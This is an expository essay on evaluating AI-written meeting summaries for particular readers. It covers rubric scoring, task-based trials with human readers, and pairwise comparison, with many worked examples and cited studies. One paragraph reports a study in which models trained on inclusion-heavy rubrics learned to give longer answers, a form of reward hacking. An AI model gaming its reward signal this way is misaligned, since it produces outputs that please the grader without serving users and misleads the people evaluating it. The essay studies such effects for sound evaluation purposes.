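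Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model decides whether the response meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring procedure. If criterion *j* is worth $w_j$ points, and $z_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The denominator includes only positive points, so a perfect response scores 1 and a bad one can score below 0. The overall result is the average of the conversation scores, with each conversation counting equally however many criteria it has. X scores 8/8 for Priya. If Y ended with the false sentence about recording calls, it would lose its only point for having four sentences and take the 4-point penalty for the false one, scoring −4/8, or −0.5.

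In one of the conversations, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric has 14 criteria. It gives 10 points for telling her that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer and 7 for explaining that walking and drinking may help a prolonged labour, and it subtracts 10 for recommending grasping the baby's head and pulling strongly. A general criterion such as "accurate and complete" would leave the judge to work all of this out.

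*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how consistently physicians apply such criteria. OpenAI had collected 60,896 yes/no judgements from 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of response and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict. GPT-4.1, used as the judge model, reached an average F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' answers, roughly the same as physicians reached with one another.

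These figures cover physician agreement on only 34 criteria that many conversations share. Nobody made the same check on the thousands of case-specific criteria.

The analysis supports writing a full reader profile. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of combinations when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant information, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. The writer of a rubric can often supply missing information, for example by stating whether the finance director already knows the original launch date. But this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a better profile won't remove most of the disagreement.

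### General or case-specific criteria

Few organisations can employ 262 experts for 11 months. *Health-SCORE* is a cheaper alternative that applies one list of general criteria, such as whether the response suggests consulting a healthcare provider, to all conversations. But general criteria are easier to satisfy. Across the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, responses met 60.2% of the general criteria and 38.8% of the case-specific ones. A system can therefore score well for manners and caution without addressing the patient's problem.

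Case-specific criteria help partly because they contain pieces of the right answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. With the official answer and detailed marking criteria, the judge models' agreement was 0.880, where 1 means they are interchangeable. With the official answer but no criteria, it was 0.888. When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7% of the maximum.

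A meeting has no official answer, so the criteria have to include the facts the judge needs. Priya's rubric names the login bug and Friday, but someone has to go through the transcript before writing it, as with a reference summary.

A compromise is to write the rubric for the reader and leave out details of the particular meeting. Priya's main criterion would become "states every task assigned to this reader, with its deadline". The same rubric would work for next week's meeting, and a program could apply it before anyone sent out the summary. Kirstein and colleagues take a related approach in P-MESA, a judge that assesses how well a meeting summary fits a described reader on several set dimensions. However, the judge must find Priya's tasks in the transcript without help, and it may miss the same task the summary missed.

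### Trying the rubric on difficult cases

A rubric can look sensible and still give absurd scores. An inexpensive check is to score a few texts whose quality is obvious. Here are the results for the two rubrics, including the call-recording penalty:

| Text | Priya's score | Finance director's score |
|---|---|---|
| No summary at all | 1 | 0 |
| The other reader's summary | 1 | 1 |
| The reader's own summary plus the false sentence | 4 | 4 |
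| The complete transcript | 7 | 8 |

An empty page gets a point under Priya's rubric because it has fewer than four sentences. This is easy to fix by giving the point only to summaries that mention her task. The more serious problem, in the last row, is that an hour of transcript gets full marks under the finance director's rubric and loses only one point under Priya's. This happens because both rubrics list things to include, and a longer text is more likely to include them.

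Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that models trained on rubrics that mostly list things to include tended to give longer answers, which judges without the rubric liked less. Lin found that longer answers to the same exam question scored higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7. But writers who generally wrote more didn't score higher overall, so Lin concluded that the judges were rewarding content and not length. That is reassuring for an exam, where the aim is to cover more of the answer. A summary is meant to leave things out, so rewarding every extra piece of content can be a fault even if the judge doesn't favor length itself.

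One remedy is to adjust the scores for length afterwards. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measures how scores varied with length when two models answered 406 clinical questions with instructions to be concise, to be detailed, or neither. It then uses that relation to correct the scores of ten models. Asking for detail also changes an answer's content, so the correction shows how sensitive the scores are to length but can't remove the effect of length.

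Another remedy is to put length into the rubric. *Health-SCORE* has an item against responses that are long, redundant, too detailed or full of jargon. The item covers so many faults that a developer who sees a "no" can't tell which one to fix. For Priya, a simpler solution is to make the three-sentence limit a requirement. The finance director's rubric has no limit and needs one too.

Double counting is harder to notice. In the physicians' rubric for the woman in labour, the positive criteria add up to 75 points. Four of them, worth 37 points in total, concern getting her to a hospital or other help, and another criterion takes away 10 points if the response fails to advise her to prepare for transfer. A response that never mentions transfer can end up 47 points behind one that covers it fully. The physicians may have wanted this, because transfer could save her life. But a reader of the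 rubric has to add up several criteria to see how much depends on one piece of advice. A single criterion worth more points would be clearer. Adding a 4-point penalty for omitting the bug to Priya's rubric would also count the omission twice, and the launch-only summary would fall from 4 points to 0.

The trial should include the judge model. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained programs to predict judge models' verdicts from the rubric's wording, without the responses, and had some success. When the researchers reversed a criterion or a response, the verdict often stayed the same. The writer of Priya's rubric could run the same test by asking the judge whether X includes her task and then, separately, whether X omits it. A judge that answers yes to both questions isn't reliable enough to use.

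Zhang and colleagues had their annotators write criteria before seeing any responses, so that no particular response could influence the standard, and then checked the rubrics on other responses. This order is sensible, even though people often change their minds about what they want after reading real outputs.

### Who should write the criteria

Writing rubrics by hand is slow, so many developers ask a language model to do it. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) examined how specific a rubric should be and whether a model can write it. Using HealthBench conversations, they paired good responses written by physicians with bad ones written by a model that followed criteria from unrelated conversations.

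Several judge models from the Qwen family then scored both responses under four conditions: with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 criteria that many conversations share, and with the physicians' criteria for that conversation. The judges identified the good response most often when they used the physicians' criteria. With coarser rubrics, both responses often met the same criteria and tied.

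The design favours specific criteria, because the bad responses met somebody else's needs. The result is therefore more relevant to the project meeting, where X is a bad summary for the finance director for the same reason. It is less relevant to choosing between two summaries that both address the right reader.

Dhole and Agichtein next had a model, Qwen3-14B, write the criteria. With only the conversation to go on, it produced sensible but generic lists. For the woman in labour, its criteria covered urgency and transfer but missed much of the practical advice in the physicians' rubric. The model also mistakenly gave negative points to five things a good response should do, such as avoiding diagnoses without an examination. The positive points in its list add up to 17 and the negative to −17, so a response that did everything right would score 0.

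Over 300 conversations, scores from the model's rubrics had a Spearman correlation of 0.426 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. The average score was −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians'. Reversed penalties like these probably account for part of the difference. *RubricRAG* is named for its method of first showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar conversations. This raised the correlation to 0.545 and the average to 0.408. The resulting criteria were more specific but overlapped more.

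Zhang and colleagues built *RubricBench* to measure the difference between human-written and model-written rubrics. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about everyday topics, programming, science and safety. People had already chosen the better response in each pair. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged them into a rubric of 2 to 10 items. Judge models then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human one. The table shows four of the seven judges and the percentage of pairs in which each agreed with people.

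| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven judges, human rubrics were better by 22 to 28 percentage points. More computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics for each request instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% after one round of revision and 58.2% after two. Adding two human criteria per request raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and adding eight raised it to 85.3%.

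The models mainly had trouble identifying what mattered. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched none of the human ones. In one case, a user asked for a program to translate every database query from one system to another. The human rubric required the response to say that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric required a particular software library instead, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle every query.

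The pairs were deliberately difficult. In many of them the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than the 50% they would get by guessing. The gap could be smaller on ordinary pairs, but model-written rubrics may still lower accuracy there. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three more general collections, where it averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with one it wrote itself.

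Sun and colleagues also found a way to almost close the gap on *RubricBench*. They started from 36,591 pairs in which people had preferred one response to the other. For each pair, a language model proposed criteria that distinguished the two responses, rather than criteria for a good response in general. A program then learned how to weight the criteria and which ones suited a given request. It repeatedly went back to the pairs it still got wrong or only just got right. With six criteria per request, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% using the human rubrics and 59.0% using its own. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when all six criteria counted equally.

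This result shows that people don't have to write the criteria themselves, but they still have to supply the preferences. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the collections behind *RubricBench*. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but the method may do less well on preferences of a different kind. Learned and human rubrics led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs. For instance, under the learned criteria, a well-organised list of suggestions won when the user had asked for a finished text. Nobody has thousands of Priya's choices between summaries, and preferences from many people would produce criteria for an average reader, which is what her rubric was meant to avoid.

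Reusing earlier human rubrics needs less data. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, sorted 917 of the *RubricBench* rubrics by the type of requirement they check, such as staying within a budget. A model then used them to draft and refine criteria for the 230 remaining requests. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 53.3%, closing 22% of the gap to the 75.1% reached with human rubrics. On HealthBench, where 1,000 earlier rubrics were available, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 52.0%. That closed about three quarters of the gap, since human rubrics reached only 56.1%. Reuse may work better within one profession, where the same requirements recur. When a stronger model wrote the criteria for *RubricBench*, the old rubrics raised accuracy only from 54.9% to 55.9%. Deng and colleagues didn't compare their method with Sun and colleagues' learned criteria.

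None of these experiments used summaries for named readers or the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better criteria. For an ordinary team, the most useful finding is probably that two human criteria per request helped more than a full model-written rubric. Priya could say in a minute that she needs her tasks, their deadlines, and any change to the launch date. A model could then turn this into checkable criteria, which she could correct after a meeting or two. The auditor won't open the file for another year and can't be asked, so someone with audit experience would have to write the criteria for that reader.

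## Testing what readers can do with a summary

Anyone who writes a rubric for Priya is predicting what will help her. Task-based evaluation tests this prediction by having people use the summary for a task and measuring how well and how quickly they do it. On this view, a summary is only as good as the work it enables, so even a well-written summary is bad if the finance director makes a bad decision because of what it left out.

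### The librarians' decisions

Spärck Jones illustrated this with librarians who use summaries of reviews to decide which books to buy. An evaluator could first check that each summary has the right administrative details, which is easy but has little to do with buying. Recording whether librarians can reach a decision at all would be more useful. But a librarian who can't decide may have a good summary of a review that gave no clear opinion. She thought that, strictly, a summary works only if librarians make the same decision they would have made after reading the full review.

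She expected this to be hard to test. Decisions based on summaries have to be independent of those based on reviews, which takes careful sampling. The study might also have to be large, because librarians respond to other things, such as a book's price.

Dorr, Monz and colleagues (2005), in *A Methodology for Extrinsic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, applied much the same test to news. Ten people read descriptions of three events and decided which of 20 stories were relevant to each. They saw every story as a headline and as a specially written one-line summary, and only afterwards in full. For a set *D* of summaries *s* and their full stories *d*, let $j(s,d)$ be 1 if a person made the same decision from both and 0 otherwise. The score is

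$$\text{Relevance-Prediction}=\frac{\sum_{(s,d)\in D} j(s,d)}{|D|}$$

Dorr and colleagues found that people made the same relevance judgement from a one-line summary as from the full story 81% of the time, and took 4.6 seconds instead of 13.4. Headlines scored 76%, which was not significantly lower. When the standard was other people's relevance judgements, the one-line summaries scored 68%. Dorr and colleagues argued that a person browsing the news wants to know whether a story will interest them, not whether it would interest somebody else.

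The 81% figure is hard to judge because people also change their minds when they reread a text. If readers of the full stories had agreed with themselves only 90% of the time on a second reading, 81% would be close to the best any summary could do.

The librarians' test also assumes that people decide well when they have the source. A finance director reading an hour of transcript might overlook the £40,000, while one who read summary Y would not. Their decisions would differ, and the summary reader's would be better. When a task has a right answer, that answer is a safer standard than what readers of the source decide.

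### Three groups of readers

A fuller design divides similar readers at random into three groups. One group gets the source, one gets the summary and one gets no text. All three do the same task, and the evaluator records each reader's accuracy, completion time and confidence. Each group needs different people, because anyone who had already read the source would remember it when tested on the summary.

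The no-text group shows what people could have done anyway. If *A* is the share of a group that does the task correctly, then

$$\text{benefit kept}=\frac{A_{\text{summary}}-A_{\text{no text}}}{A_{\text{source}}-A_{\text{no text}}}$$

For the project meeting, engineers who weren't there could plan Priya's week, and managers could revise the finance director's forecast. A plan is correct if it has the login bug fixed by Friday and the launch on 17 March. A forecast is correct if it allows for the overspend, which some managers could work out from the accounts. Suppose the results were:

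| Task | Transcript | X | Y | No text | Benefit kept by X | Benefit kept by Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Priya's week | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Revise the forecast | 80% | 40% | 76% | 40% | 0% | 90% |

Without the no-text group, X would seem half as useful to the managers as the transcript, although they learned nothing from it that helped.

Confidence matters because a summary can do harm that the accuracy figures don't show. An engineer who has read nothing knows she has missed something and may ask a colleague, while one who has read Y may think she is up to date. Both plans leave out the bug, but the engineer who read Y is less likely to discover this before Friday.

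### Relevance decisions in SUMMAC

The main experiments compared summaries with full texts or with simpler aids, but none included a group given no text. SUMMAC, which the US government completed in 1998, was the first large experiment run independently of the systems' developers. Hand had pointed out in *A Proposal for Task-based Evaluation of Text Summarization Systems* that developers did all the existing evaluations, usually to improve how their own systems picked sentences. The new evaluation was to focus on users' needs.

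Mani, House and colleagues (1999) tested 16 summarization systems with 51 professional information analysts in *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation*. In one task, an analyst saw a topic and a text and decided whether the text was relevant to the topic, without knowing whether it was a full newspaper article or a summary of one. The correct answers came from earlier judgements of the full articles. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's totals.

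| What the analyst read | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (F1) | Relevant articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 0.67 | 41% |
| Summary of any length | 33.1 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Summary of at most 10% of the article | 19.8 | 0.53 | 56% |
| First 10% of the article | 23.2 | 0.42 | 69% |

Summaries with no length limit nearly halved the time analysts took to judge whether articles were relevant, with no significant loss of accuracy, so Mani and colleagues called summaries very effective for the task. Analysts worked even faster with summaries limited to 10% of the article's length, but they were significantly less accurate. They missed more of the relevant articles, though they accepted no more irrelevant ones.

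In another task, analysts assigned each article to one of five topics or to none. Compared with full articles, the 10% summaries cut the time from 43 seconds to 25 and lowered F1 from 0.50 to 0.43. The drop in F1 was not statistically significant, but it is too large to conclude that the summaries lost nothing. An F1 of 0.50 with full articles also means that the task was very hard even without summaries.

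Some of the apparent errors may have been differences of opinion. When 14 analysts read the same full articles for the relevance task, all 14 agreed on only 16.6% of the articles. Dorr and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each reader's judgments of the summaries with the same reader's judgments of the full articles.

### A summary can suit one task and not another

In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had graduate students do three tasks with news articles or with summaries written by people and eight systems. The students answered questions about an article, chose subject labels for it from a list of 11, or rated the similarity of two articles from 1 to 4. Each student saw only one version of any article and the same number of texts from each system, so that a strong student couldn't give one system an advantage.

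| Task | Time with the article | Time with a summary | Result with the article | Result with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 212 s | 88 s | 51% exactly right | 24% exactly right |
| Choosing labels | 73 s | 30 s | 88% right | 89% right |
| Rating similarity | 38 s | 22 s | Squared error 0.91 | Squared error 1.02 |

Summaries saved a good deal of time on every task, but the students got fewer than half as many questions exactly right as they did with the articles. On the two tasks that needed only an overall impression, they did as well or nearly as well with summaries, and slightly better than with the articles when the summaries were written by humans. Pu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in an article can get in the way, and they noticed that students tended to give longer texts too many labels.

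The best system also depended on the task. GPT-3 ranked second for labelling but second to last for answering questions, because its summaries were general and often left out names, dates and numbers. BRIO, which was trained on news summaries full of these details, ranked first of the eight systems for answering questions. These systems are obsolete, and the students were reading in a second language, which may have increased the time saved. But X and Y differ in the same way, since each includes details that are necessary for one job but not for another.

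### Auditing a decision

The auditor's job takes longer than labelling a news story. In *Extrinsic Summarization Evaluation*, Murray, Kleinbauer and colleagues (2009) gave 50 people a very similar task, which they called a decision audit. Over four meetings, a team designing a remote control had discussed how to separate the common functions from the rare ones. The team considered two remotes, then a sliding compartment, and finally chose an on-screen menu. Each participant had 45 minutes to find and write down the decision, the alternatives, and the reasons for and against them.

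Everyone could read transcripts and play recordings of the meetings. Each person also had one of five aids, with ten people per aid. Judges then counted how many items from an agreed list each answer contained.

| Aid | Items found | Clicks on the recordings | "Able to efficiently find" information (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 keywords per meeting | 4.25 | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| Automatic extracts, accurate transcript | 7.2 | 14.4 | 3.4 |
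| Automatic extracts, faulty transcript | 5.05 | 40.4 | 2.5 |
| Partly automatic summaries | 7.4 | 20.6 | 2.65 |
| Human summaries | 9.45 | 16.6 | 4.0 |

People with human summaries found more than twice as many items as people with keywords, the only statistically significant difference in the number found. The human summaries had a separate section for decisions, which suited the task. Individual results varied so widely that groups of ten could reveal only large differences between aids. Even with the human summaries, some people found one or two items and others found 16 or 17.

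### Recaps of people's own meetings

Asthana and colleagues tested their highlights and minutes in a 90-minute session with each of seven Microsoft employees, using recaps of a meeting from a week or two earlier. The employees picked out what mattered for their work and what they would share, then added, corrected and deleted entries while thinking aloud.

The employees noticed faults that an outsider could easily miss. One worried that a list full of small corrections would hide the main task. Another found no notes on the discussion where the team chose a smaller dataset. Four of the seven used the highlights as reminders, and some used them to plan the next week's work. The recaps came from small models, so their mistakes are a poor guide to current systems. A current system could still bury a main task among minor ones, though.

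The study collected opinions and observed behaviour but did not measure time, accuracy or decisions. Four employees thought tasks took longer to find in the long minutes than in the highlights. One said of a colleague who had missed a meeting, "I think they could understand this in 5 minutes". A task-based test would have given the recap to that colleague and checked whether they understood it in that time.

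The employees had been at the meetings, so they could use their memories to make sense of a bad recap. One who was puzzled by a muddled note opened the transcript around it and remembered what had happened. Priya has no such memories, so a recap that works for people who were there may not work for her.

### Cost, effort and other causes

Task-based tests take a lot of people's time. SUMMAC's analysts spent 16 to 20 hours each, or 800 to 1,000 hours in total. Murray and colleagues needed less than an hour from each participant, but they tested only one question about one team. A company also can't assume that a result for one task holds for others. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, how useful a system's summaries were for answering questions had almost no correlation with how useful they were for labelling (between −0.2 and 0.2).

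Defenders of the approach can reply that a company could run a trial only when it chooses a system, using the two or three tasks that matter most, and check everyday summaries with a rubric. The trial would also show whether the rubric's scores predict how well people do the tasks.

Watching people use summaries in their ordinary work costs less than running a trial. Asthana and colleagues suggest treating edits, sharing and visits to the transcript as signs of how good a recap is. Some of these signs are ambiguous. A reader may open the transcript because a point is important or because the recap is unclear. They may delete a task because it is wrong, repeated or already done.

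Skilled readers can also make a bad summary look good. In the decision audit, one group used transcripts from speech recognition software that got about 39% of the words wrong. They clicked on the recordings almost three times as often as the group with accurate transcripts, and Murray and colleagues concluded that they had adapted well enough to do the task. That conclusion is a little generous, since they found 5.05 items on average, compared with 7.2 for the other group. The difference wasn't significant, but with only ten people in each group, that doesn't show the errors were harmless. The readers' extra effort probably hid part of the damage.

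A test should measure readers' effort as well as their accuracy, and give them only what they would have in practice. If a company deletes its transcripts, readers in the trial shouldn't have them. Spärck Jones expected evaluation to be harder when users are tolerant, their tasks are loosely defined, and they have other tools to help them, as in most office work.

Readers may also complete a test without using the summary. Murray and colleagues describe an earlier test in which people had to decide whether statements such as "Susan says the footstool is expensive" were true of a meeting. Anyone could simply search the transcript for "footstool". Murray and colleagues chose the decision audit partly because readers couldn't complete it with a simple search.

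Outcomes depend on many things besides the summary. Priya may miss Friday's deadline because the bug is difficult, or meet it because a colleague reminded her. Random assignment spreads these influences across the groups, but it takes many readers to even them out. Judging Priya's plan for the week takes less effort than waiting to see whether she fixes the bug, because fewer other things affect the plan. However, a good plan doesn't guarantee the result the company wants.

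### Deciding quickly and wrongly

Saving time is worthwhile only if it outweighs the harm from extra mistakes. In SUMMAC, analysts who read 10% summaries instead of full articles saved about 65 minutes per 100 articles and missed about nine more relevant ones, so they saved about seven minutes for each extra miss. That may be worthwhile for someone following the news, but it would be terrible for an auditor who missed the only objection on file. With no limit on summary length, analysts saved about 43 minutes and missed about two more relevant articles, a difference that could be due to chance.

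Pu and colleagues weighed time against accuracy and concluded that summaries were clearly beneficial overall. For answering questions, where accuracy fell by more than half, that conclusion is hard to accept unless wrong answers do very little harm. The right balance depends on the reader's work, so a trial should report time and accuracy separately.

Asking readers whether they succeeded is an unreliable test. In the decision audit, the number of items people found correlated only 0.39 with how far they felt they had completed the task. Quite a few people with low scores rated themselves highly. Murray and colleagues suggest that someone who had found four or five items may not have known how many more there were.

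### When answering questions is enough

Instead of running a full trial, evaluators often check whether a summary contains the answers to a set of questions. In SUMMAC's version, evaluators wrote questions about a topic, such as which prisons were overcrowded, and marked every passage in the articles that answered them. They then counted how many of the answers each summary contained. A program that measured the overlap between the summaries and the marked passages gave almost the same scores (a correlation above 0.97). The two systems that led on relevance decisions also came top on two of the three topics, so the question test agreed fairly well with the full trial. Longer summaries tended to contain more answers, so evaluators who use this method should also limit length or reading time.

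The result depends heavily on where the questions come from. Pu and colleagues wrote one set of questions from the human-written summaries instead of the articles. Students who read those summaries got 54% of the answers exactly right, while students who read the full articles got 32%. Some answers marked wrong probably matched the article but not the summary. Evaluators should base the questions on the reader's task and take the answers from the source.

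Questions are adequate when the task is mainly to find facts that the evaluator can list in advance. If someone can tell from X what Priya must fix, by when, and when the launch is, they can probably plan her week. Asking real readers questions can also reveal problems that a rubric misses. For example, X gets full credit for the deadline under Priya's rubric, but the auditor couldn't use X to answer "On what date was the fix due?"

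Questions are a weaker substitute when readers must weigh facts against one another. Across the eight systems that Pu and colleagues tested, ROUGE-2 correlated at 0.89 with exactly right answers but at only 0.23 with labelling accuracy. So a measure that works for finding facts may not work for overall judgements. The finance director can read the £40,000 in Y, but needs more than that figure to decide whether to cut costs or find more money. A trial in which managers make that choice would be a better test.

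To test a summary for the auditor, an evaluator could ask its readers whether anyone at the meeting raised a concern that went unanswered. A reader of Y might well answer "no", because Y doesn't mention Tom. The evaluator should offer "can't tell from this summary" as an answer and give it more credit than a confident "no", since an auditor who can't tell may still look for the transcript.

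## Can quality be written down in advance, or only recognised by comparing?

Whoever writes those questions for the auditor, or a rubric for Priya, has to know beforehand what will matter. Supporters of comparative judgement doubt that people can reliably say this in advance. They show a judge two summaries, ask which is better, and build a ranking from many such choices.

### Why comparing can be easier than rating

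The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing alone. A judge who rates summaries from 1 to 5 uses a personal scale, so a strict judge's 3 may mean the same as a lenient judge's 4. When a judge compares two summaries, the same strictness applies to both, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Education researchers later tried comparing essays, which can be hard to mark reliably with rubrics. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Judges find comparing less demanding, and it can bring out qualities that are hard to specify beforehand, such as creativity or persuasiveness.

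Something similar could happen with Priya. Suppose two summaries both give her task, its deadline and the new launch date, so both score 8 out of 8 on her rubric. One mentions "the login bug" and the other "the login bug that locks people out after a password reset". If the team has several login bugs, Priya would choose the second summary at once, but she might never have thought to list "describes the bug well enough to find it" in her rubric.

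Art experts show the same pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same 50 paintings in each category, once with marks from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between pairs. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. But the comparisons gave no common scale, so they couldn't show whether the best painting in one category was better than the best in another. Similarly, a company that compared summaries of each meeting separately couldn't tell from those comparisons which meetings had bad summaries.

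### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each summary a score θ and assumes that

$$P(X\text{ beats }Y)=\frac{e^{\theta_X}}{e^{\theta_X}+e^{\theta_Y}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_X-\theta_Y=\ln\frac{P(X\text{ beats }Y)}{P(Y\text{ beats }X)}$$

If X beats Y in 75% of comparisons, the gap between them is ln 3, or 1.10. If Y also beats a third summary, Z, 75% of the time, the gap between X and Z is 2.20, and the model predicts that X will beat Z 90% of the time. Judges therefore don't have to compare every pair.

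In 2020, OpenAI collected people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a model to predict which summary people would prefer, and then trained a summariser to write summaries that scored highly on that model. Developers later used the same approach to train general chatbots.

### When the judges want different things

Suppose 100 employees compare X and Y. All 60 engineers prefer X, and all 40 finance staff prefer Y. The fitted gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of X. The model correctly predicts that an employee picked at random will choose X 60% of the time, but none of the 100 people has the mild preference for X that it describes. If the company asked 30 more finance staff who also preferred Y, Y would lead by ln(70/60), or about 0.15, although nobody had changed their mind.

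The model also doesn't capture how much each choice matters to the person making it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when judges differ in ways the data don't record, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for how often it beats the others, however slight the preference.

The result can go wrong if we change the example so that each engineer favours X by 2 on the model's scale and each finance employee favours Y by 4, because a missed overspend does more damage than a missed bug. On average, Y is ahead by 0.4. But the engineers choose X 88% of the time and the finance staff 2% of the time, so X wins 54% of the votes and comes out ahead by 0.14.

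Asking more people one question each can't correct this. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that asking each person several times can, because how consistently someone chooses indicates how strong their preference is. With a simple average of each person's estimated preferences, the number of repeats needed can grow with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit that the evaluator wants to detect. With Aiyer and Shao's better methods, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ.

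Their mathematics treats the repeated answers as independent, but Priya would probably remember X and Y, so an evaluator would have to show her new summaries from the same two systems. A company that can send each reader a different summary doesn't need the average.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Most of the votes with a clear winner were cancelled out by opposite votes on the same pair of models.

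When Moondra and colleagues grouped the votes by language, people within a group agreed far more, while random grouping increased agreement much less. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but last of 52 for the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Five separate rankings could account reasonably well for 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single overall ranking.

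An evaluator who knows who cast each vote can allow for such differences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a version of Bradley–Terry that adjusts each model's score for the judge's age, ethnic and political group. For the project meeting, the evaluator would adjust for the reader's job. This makes comparison less simple, because someone must decide beforehand which differences between readers to record.

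### Lawyers who compared and lawyers who scored

*JudgmentBench* directly tests rubrics against comparisons. Yang and colleagues took 30 legal tasks from a private collection, such as analysing a court order or drafting a checklist for a share purchase. Lawyers had already written a rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote 50 versions of each task at each of three quality levels: intermediate, good and excellent. Its instructions set the level for six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

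Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the results. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. They alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
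| How often an individual judgement favoured the higher level (50% is chance) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it is for any one lawyer. Individual comparisons favoured the intended output only two times in three, but errors tend to cancel when many people vote. If 17 lawyers each have a 67% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, pooling votes can't help in the same way, because every lawyer who uses it will make the same error. So the 0.908 is relevant to a company that can ask many judges, and the 66.9% to one that asks a single judge about a single pair.

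The rubrics did badly mainly because they usually gave the same points to outputs from different quality levels. This happened in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. When an excellent output was compared with a good one on a single criterion, the excellent one got more points 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time, and the rest were ties.

### What the lawyers may have been responding to

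Better outputs in this experiment were almost always longer. A judge who always picked the longer one would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker outputs to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The share of choices favouring the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, below chance.

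If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 43% to 94%). The rewritten outputs may also have contained more useful analysis, so the lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them. But a method that ignored length would have done worse on this test, whether or not it was better at judging legal work. This matters a great deal for summaries because they are supposed to be short, and raters of news summaries also tended to favour longer ones.

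The quality levels have another weakness. An output counts as "excellent" because Claude was told to write an excellent one, and all six qualities rose or fell together, whereas X and Y are each good at one thing and bad at another. Yang and colleagues also tested outputs with mixed qualities, and GPT-5.4 still matched the intended order more often when comparing (58%) than when scoring (45%). They didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

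Different rubrics might also have done better. The lawyers wrote the ones in the experiment to check whether an answer covered the right points, not to separate these three levels. Yang and colleagues examined five of the rubrics and found that 67 of their 84 items related to one of the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons beat these particular rubrics, not that nobody could have written better ones.

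It also doesn't show that comparison works by drawing on expertise that people can't put into words. If comparison worked that way, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from it, but the seven with at least 20 years' experience gained the least. They favoured the better output 55.7% of the time when comparing and 50.6% of the time when scoring with a rubric. This is only weak evidence, because the group was so small.

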